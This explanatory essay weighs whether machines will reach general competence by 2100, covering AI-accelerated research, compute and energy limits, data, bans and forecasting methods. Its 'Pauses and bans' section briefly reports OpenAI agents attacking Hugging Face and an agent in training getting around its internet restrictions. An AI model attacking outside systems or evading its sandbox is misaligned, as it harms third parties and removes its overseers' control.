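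OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Still, OpenAI's researchers clearly found the agents useful. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog (Willison, 2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

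Independent tests have been less encouraging. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts to have language models do research on their own and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Four attempts are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

METR tested AI models on a task where success is easy to measure, the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, their 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then had six AI models try to beat a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. By METR's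 estimate, people could have achieved about a 4 per cent improvement for that amount, but the models made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot clears those quickly, and people still have to climb for the rest. A taller robot reaches more apples, so the outcome depends on whether each new model can make discoveries the previous one could not.

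Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to try, a skill many researchers call taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by people. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing well at a single step is easier than planning a year's research, but critics had expected it to remain a human skill for longer.

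### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development came out on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. METR found that since October 2025 the company's scores on its own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as two years of progress in one.

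METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic had not previously reported a sustained doubling of its pace. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September document on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later one on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

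In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's overall progress could have sped up much less. In the ten-week project above, doing the five weeks of human work 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

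There are also good reasons to be cautious about the main result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the removal means that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

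A company that gives every researcher a good assistant may make progress twice as fast from then on without speeding up any further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this one-time speedup from continuing acceleration by using a reproduction number. As in Turing's comparison with a nuclear pile, gains compound if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

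### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They used Epoch's index to link software to research. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only when those 4.5 points also double the amount of research a company does, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

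When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. That works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and warn that their whole calculation is rough.

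They also think the link is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company found them much more valuable than before. The average over 16 points could therefore be much lower than the figure for the latest few.

In his September 2026 article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, though he still predicted very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the figure at only about 1.7 times, but it depends heavily on the engineers' reports. If the engineers' real gain was 1.5-fold, the calculation gives about 2.6 per cent a point, and the loop would have to be six times as strong.

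Naam also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings weaken the second argument, at least for Anthropic. They don't refute his main estimate, because the company's training compute was still growing while its pace of progress doubled. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require progress to keep accelerating without that growth.

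The researchers whose paper GovAI summarises are more worried. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that an intelligence explosion could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, compressing years of progress into months or less. They don't claim that it is certain, and InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could prevent it.

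Hinton and the others disagree with Cunningham's group less than it may seem. Cunningham's group calculates the loop's strength while people still do much of the research, whereas Hinton and the others are mainly concerned with what would happen once machines did all of it. At that point, better software would add machine researchers directly, and the loop's strength would depend mostly on r and the computing power available for experiments. Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so either an explosion or a fizzle remains possible.

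Reports since then suggest that machines are taking over more of the work. According to *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated a new version of Astra "High" for AI self-improvement on 17 November. In OpenAI's safety framework, a "High" model helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Only the next level, "Critical", covers fully automated research. The blog also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. He meant that researchers and models were building the next models together.

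Even full automation might speed up progress unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think machines are more likely to accelerate first at tasks that a program can check, such as making software faster or proving theorems. But if machines discovered a way for models to keep learning after release, that could close one of the main gaps in general competence.

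## What could keep the threshold out of reach until 2100?

Machines could reach general competence even if progress doesn't accelerate, so an obstacle would have to last for most of the century to prevent it. A chip shortage that ended in 2040, for example, would still leave researchers 60 years before 2100.

### How far can computing power grow?

Developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that rate continued until 2100, training compute would grow by a factor of 5⁷⁴, or about 10⁵², which no supply of chips or energy could support.

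The present growth in training computation will probably end long before 2100, because most of it comes from rising spending. The computation that a dollar buys rises about 1.5-fold a year, while training costs rise 3.5-fold. If costs kept rising at that rate from $1 billion today, a training run would cost more than the world's annual output in under ten years. Developers have also trained models for longer, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft upper limit. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of the chips, Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend on total chip production, and AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

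After that, growth will depend more on better chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present kind of chip, known as CMOS, can improve. These chips lose energy mainly when transistors switch and when the wires between them charge:

energy per operation = Q × n + C × L × n × V²

- Q is the heat from one transistor switching.
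- n is the number of transistors that switch, and of wires that charge, in each operation.
- C is the capacitance of a given length of wire, or how much charge it holds per volt.
- L is the average length of a wire.
- V is the voltage.

Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut the second term 36-fold. Far below that, "on" and "off" become so hard to tell apart that correcting the errors would probably cancel the savings. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's 2022 H100, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, chips would reach this limit in the mid-2040s. They would then perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, six times as many as a brain does by Carlsmith's central estimate.

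Other designs might go further. Ordinary chips constantly discard information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so a 0 doesn't reveal which pair produced it. Under Landauer's principle, losing information this way releases at least a minimum amount of heat. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around this limit is reversible computing, in which a chip keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. The leading AI chips don't work this way, and nobody knows whether reversible chips would be practical.

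*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, also considers how much energy the chips could get. The table applies these estimates to the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on the assumption that the largest run keeps the same share of the world's AI computing.

| What happens by 2100 | Growth in computing | Largest training run, FLOP | Average growth per year |
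|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS chips reach their limit | 200-fold | 10²⁹ | 7% |
| AI also uses 100 times its early-2025 share of electricity | 20,000-fold | 10³¹ | 14% |
| Chips approach Landauer's limit instead, with the same electricity | 10⁸-fold | 5 × 10³⁴ | 28% |
| The world also captures 3,000 times as much energy | 3 × 10¹¹-fold | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 43% |

The last row is unrealistic because it would take more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Even 1.4-fold growth a year would multiply training compute by nearly 10¹¹ by 2100, so that pace probably can't last either. But the second row needs only better versions of today's chips and 10 to 30 per cent of today's electricity. Its total exceeds 10³⁰ FLOP, one of the amounts that Cotra's method suggested might be enough.

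Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Physical limits will slow the growth of computing power, but they are a weak reason to expect that the threshold won't be crossed by 2100.

### Have chips already stopped improving?

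In 2015, Dettmers thought that slow hardware might delay a singularity beyond 2100, and he now expects AI to reach hardware limits within a few years. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than moving data does, so memory now fills most of a chip. Dettmers says that since 2018 designers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and numbers with fewer digits. He also holds that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Chips used to provide that growth, and without it he thought AI had one or two years of scaling left.

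The claim about 2018 looks wrong. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so it delivers 37 times the performance for the price. Epoch adjusts for numerical precision, so the gain doesn't come from calculating with fewer digits. But these are peak speeds, which don't account for the memory problem that worries Dettmers.

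Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes a newer index that addresses this problem by also accounting for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that memory and packaging limited chip production in 2025, so memory is still a constraint, but it has not stopped chips from improving.

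Dan Fu of Together AI replied that developers waste much of the hardware they have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed. Running the chips at full speed would bring at most a fivefold gain, which developers could make only once.

Dettmers has a stronger case about diminishing returns, which also appear in the scaling laws. If computing power grew more slowly, progress from scaling would slow too, although researchers would keep improving the algorithms.

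### Power, money and text

The International Energy Agency forecast in 2025 that data centres would use just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, up from about 1.5 per cent in 2024. Local shortages can hold up a project for years, but the growing power needs of the largest machines are a bigger problem. Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If a one-gigawatt site kept doubling, it would use all the world's present electricity in about 12 years. Companies will have to slow this growth well before then, although better chips will let them do more with the power they have. Forkast reports that a GB300 system ran about 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as Nvidia's older H200.

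Investors could also lose patience. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Marcus warns in *Three years on* that the wider economy has become dangerously dependent on generative AI, which he considers unreliable. Funders withdrew from AI after disappointing results in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data* argues that private investment and real revenue have ended this pattern. That is too confident, because private investors can also leave, as they left internet companies in 2000. But people kept using the internet after that crash, and a ten-year AI slump would leave 64 years of the century for a recovery.

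Developers may run out of human text before they run out of money. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that there are about 300 trillion word fragments of good text and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. But the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that training on all 300 trillion, instead of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, would lower a model's error by only about 0.05. Developers therefore need something other than more text, even if the supply lasts.

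Developers increasingly train models on data that machines generate. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse if each generation trains only on the previous one's output. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. Careful selection also makes machine-generated data more useful, though the criteria can be surprisingly loose.

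Dettmers (2026) describes how his team at the Allen Institute for AI chose a random function in working code and told a model that there was a bug somewhere after it. Usually there was no bug, but the model found something else to improve. The team had a model describe the problem, solved it again from the description, and compared the two solutions without running tests. With a couple of days of computing on such data, they could adapt a fairly small model to a private codebase. The small model matched or beat the larger one that had generated the data, at least on that code.

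Physical skills are harder, because robots have to collect much of their data by moving around. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect 5.8 million hours of experience in a year, while a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Dettmers thinks collecting data this way will always cost too much for most tasks. It would be expensive for a start-up on this scale, but an industry could afford it over several decades.

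### What if an idea is missing?

More computing and data may not help if the method is wrong. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors multiply, as in Ord's model of long tasks. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each word fragment, an answer of 10,000 fragments will almost always contain one. This would seriously limit models that could not notice and correct their mistakes, but reasoning models often can.

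His better argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that machines should learn largely from video, by predicting in outline what will happen next, without predicting details such as where every leaf on a windblown tree will go. A machine could then plan by predicting the results of different actions. The poor performance of household robots supports this argument. So does a November 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, office tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

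Like LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks research matters more than scale. He doubts that 100 times as much computing would change everything. Whatcott (2025), in *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold*, quotes him as saying that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

But LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that are looking for the missing ideas, and such searches have decades to succeed. Suppose human-level machines need one new idea, and researchers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it each year. They have an 18 per cent chance of finding it within ten years and a 78 per cent chance within the 74 years to 2100. If they need three such ideas, and can't look for one until they have found the one before, the chance over 74 years falls to about 18 per cent. Someone who expects a missing idea to hold machines back until 2100 therefore has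 to believe that several are missing or that each is extremely hard to find.

AI research could stall before it reaches the threshold. Physicists have spent decades looking for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, and Dettmers uses physics to show how progress can stall even as experiments become more expensive. But AI researchers have an advantage because they can study the brain, a working example of general intelligence.

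### Pauses and bans

People could also choose not to build such machines. In 2026 AI companies paused some of their work, but only for short periods. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But by mid-November, Epoch was testing GPT-6.2.

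Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company offered to slow down alone. In February Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

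The US government has refused to impose a slowdown. In September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. A lasting ban would need talks between the United States and China. The two countries have agreed to hold talks on AI, but neither has proposed a ban.

A ban until 2100 would have to last through about 18 American presidential terms and comparable changes of government elsewhere, and cover every country able to train advanced models. Inspectors could start with chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But a fixed limit on training compute would weaken over time. If algorithms became just 10 per cent more efficient each year, developers in 2100 could use the permitted compute to do what takes more than 1,000 times as much today. Governments would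 have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what such an agreement might achieve. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Nine have them now, far fewer than many people had feared. But a ban on advanced AI would fail if even one country broke it successfully. Governments would also have to give up a technology that could make them richer as well as stronger. They might accept this after a disaster that killed many people, but the incidents of 2026 have not been enough.

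### War and collapse

A war could delay AI unintentionally, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips and would take years to replace. But a catastrophe would prevent a crossing until 2100 only if it stopped the whole world from recovering. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about ten years of 1945, but they had help from richer countries and could buy what they no longer made. After a global nuclear war or an extremely deadly pandemic, there might be no country able to give that help or sell those goods.

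Papers and model weights could last on disks in many countries, so survivors would not have to restart AI research from scratch. They would still need working chips and reliable power to use them. Chip factories depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, so a society could have the weights of a very capable model but be unable to build a computer to run it.

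## How likely do forecasters think a crossing is before 2100?

A war, a ban or several missing ideas could delay a crossing past 2100, but nobody can measure how likely that is. Forecasters instead estimate the chance of a crossing from the history of technology, recent trends or surveys of experts. Most forecast general competence, and their answers depend heavily on how they define it.

### What 70 years of failure imply

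The simplest method uses only the length of time researchers have been trying to build AI. A workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had been trying for 70 years without success.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Applied to AGI, it assumes that the chance of arrival is the same each year and that, at the start, every value for that chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 72 after 70 years. The chance that it does not arrive in any of the next 74 years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145, which simplifies to 71/145. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2100 is therefore 74/145, or 51 per cent.

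*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) showed why this is too generous. Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 per cent, although nothing about AI has changed.

Davidson therefore chose a much lower starting chance, using other ambitious projects as a guide. For example, he listed 11 major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete. His central choice was a 1-in-300 chance in the first year, which implies an even chance of success within 299 years. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n), which gives a 74/443, or 17 per cent, chance of AGI by the end of 2100. He also considered starting chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000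 reasonable, and these give 30 and 6 per cent.

Researchers do far more work in a year now than they did in 1960, so Davidson also counted research effort instead of years. Each 1 per cent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done counted as one attempt. He assumed that this total was growing by 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general, so AI researchers were making about two and a half times as many attempts a year as he would otherwise expect. This raised his estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent. If the growth lasted until 2100, the chance by then would be about 28 per cent, but the field would need over 2,000 times as many researchers unless machines did much of the work. Counting increases in training compute instead gave 15 per cent for 2036. When Davidson combined the three methods and allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible,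 he got 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent.

These calculations ignore how close machines already are to AGI, so they would give the same answer if the best AI system of 2026 could play only draughts. Davidson accepts that some people consider current progress the most important evidence, and he meant his figures as a starting point to adjust. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* goes further, arguing that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Indeed, no data set could supply the figure of 1 in 300.

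The method is more useful for showing how little past failures prove. If the chance of success starts at 1 in 300 per year, 70 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely this century therefore needs a reason beyond the field's record to think the problem is extremely hard.

In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson noted that too much initial optimism can lower a forecast. Suppose someone gives a one-in-five chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. That person would have expected early success, so 70 years of failure would raise their estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible to about 95 per cent and leave less than a 3 per cent chance of AGI by 2100. If they had instead started with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, their forecast for 2100 would be about 13 per cent.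 Davidson also admitted that knowing about the failures may have influenced his choice of starting chances, which would make his forecasts too low.

### Asking researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of the 549 people invited replied. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. About one in six said the chance would never reach 90 per cent.

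The sample was not representative, because 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI. But the survey included 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and their median dates were 2050 for an even chance and 2070 for a 90 per cent chance, so enthusiasts alone don't explain the result.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses much larger samples and a stricter standard. It asks some participants when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when people could build machines that do the same in every occupation. The table shows the median year by which respondents saw an even chance of this happening.

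| When the researchers answered | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The last column should therefore never show a later date than the column before it, but in 2023 its date was 69 years later. One possible reason is that the second group first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

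AI Impacts also varies its wording by asking some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50 per cent, and others for the chance by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, puts the effect of such differences at 10 to 15 years. Researchers evidently don't have a settled date in mind.

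A single median year also doesn't show how uncertain forecasters are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore combines the questions about tasks and occupations to give a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This implies slightly less than 80 per cent by 2100.

AI Impacts published the newest survey in September 2026, when the data were already more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10 per cent of recipients replied. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which the sample was drawn.

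Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller, more recent poll of 103 researchers, which the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, another 44 per cent expected it within five years, and only 4 per cent thought nobody could build it. But just over half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

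Doubt used to be much more common. When the organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth asked 123 participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent answered "never". Another 41 per cent expected it to take more than 50 years. These participants answered a different question from the more recent forecasters, so doubt may have declined less than it appears.

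### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also questions superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050. The experts gave this date in answer to the second of two linked questions, so it does not by itself imply an even chance of AGI by 2050.

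The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80 per cent and, assuming agreement, gave an even chance by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The same calculation gives the other dates:

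| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians may not give the median of the experts' individual calculations. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

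To meet the institute's demanding standard, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Some of the remaining 20 per cent may therefore cover a future in which machines do most office work but fall short in a few professions, or in which the panel never agrees on whether they have passed. A machine could, however, meet the standard without being able to do simple physical tasks such as clearing a table.

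Cotra's biological anchors report also gave a probability of roughly 80 per cent by 2100. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers and forecasters read one another's work and may repeat the same mistakes.

### Forecasts of a much earlier date

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. On 26 July 2026, its forecasters' median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must do well on a Turing test, a set of Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes pictures and sound, answer difficult questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car.

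Both dates are decades earlier than the median dates for full automation in the researchers' surveys, partly because the tests are much easier. But Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts also went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even though the questions stayed the same.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which machines take over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts are mainly about the self-improvement threshold. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling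 faster than he had thought.

A serious weakness of extrapolating time horizons is that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

METR's investigation of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts again. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only an even chance of one arriving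 before 2029.

The newsletter thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance in 2027 slightly below half. Naam is much more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too heavily on benchmarks of tidy tasks that a program can mark. Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than those forecasts imply. The length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could do internally with an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

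Naam's data are a good reason to doubt a forecast for 2027, but they matter much less for one that runs to 2100.

### Multiplying ten conditions

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far lower figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They meant machines that can do nearly all valuable human work for no more than it costs to employ people. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiplied the results:

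| What must happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for a person's work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
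| Problems caused by AI don't delay it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The result is very sensitive to the individual estimates. If every condition had an 80 per cent chance, the product would be 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it would be 35 per cent. Forecasters who are slightly too cautious about each of the ten conditions can therefore make a likely event look remote.

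Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that people rarely give any stage a chance close to 100 per cent, even when success at the earlier stages would make it almost certain, and that they tend to overlook ways to reach the same result without completing every stage.

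Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid the first mistake by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, but this is difficult to do well. Their fifth estimate requires us to imagine a world in which AGI exists, learns faster than people, costs less than $25 an hour and can control cheap robots. Companies in that world would have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power stations, and the machines could help. A 46 per cent chance that chip and power production would grow enough looks low.

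The list is still a useful check on more optimistic forecasts. Someone who gives a single date in a survey may forget that machines need factories, electricity and robots before they can do all human work. A forecaster who expects only office work from AGI can drop the condition about robots, but that raises the product to only about 0.7 per cent.

However, the estimate is much less relevant to 2100 than to 2043, because temporary setbacks matter less over a longer period and researchers would have 57 more years to meet the technical conditions. If every condition had a 95 per cent chance of being met by 2100, the combined probability would be 60 per cent.

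Davidson also examined models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances than his simpler method in the early decades, but their yearly chances later came within a factor of two of that method's. Someone who doesn't know how many steps there are also doesn't know how many remain, and after decades of work there could be only one left.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

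The best-known failed prediction is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost 30 years after their deadline.

Simon's confidence wasn't typical even then. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take machines to reach adult human intelligence. Only 1 per cent chose ten years, and 17 per cent chose 20 years. Famous predictions are therefore a poor guide to what the field expected.

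The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic of the period, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on practical skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that programmers could not capture these in explicit rules. He was right that Simon's date was far too early, and rule-based programs did run into the problems he described. But his judgement of particular abilities was less reliable. In 1965 he pointed out that no chess program could play even at an amateur level, and two years later one beat him. Neural networks have since learned many skills that nobody wrote down as rules. The weakness he identified in rule-based programming didn't show how long it would take to find another method.

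Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions of AGI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. If they always did, we could learn very little from the dates. But the AI Impacts surveys no longer fit the pattern well. The median date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in late 2024. Researchers have been responding to what machines can do, though they may have overreacted.

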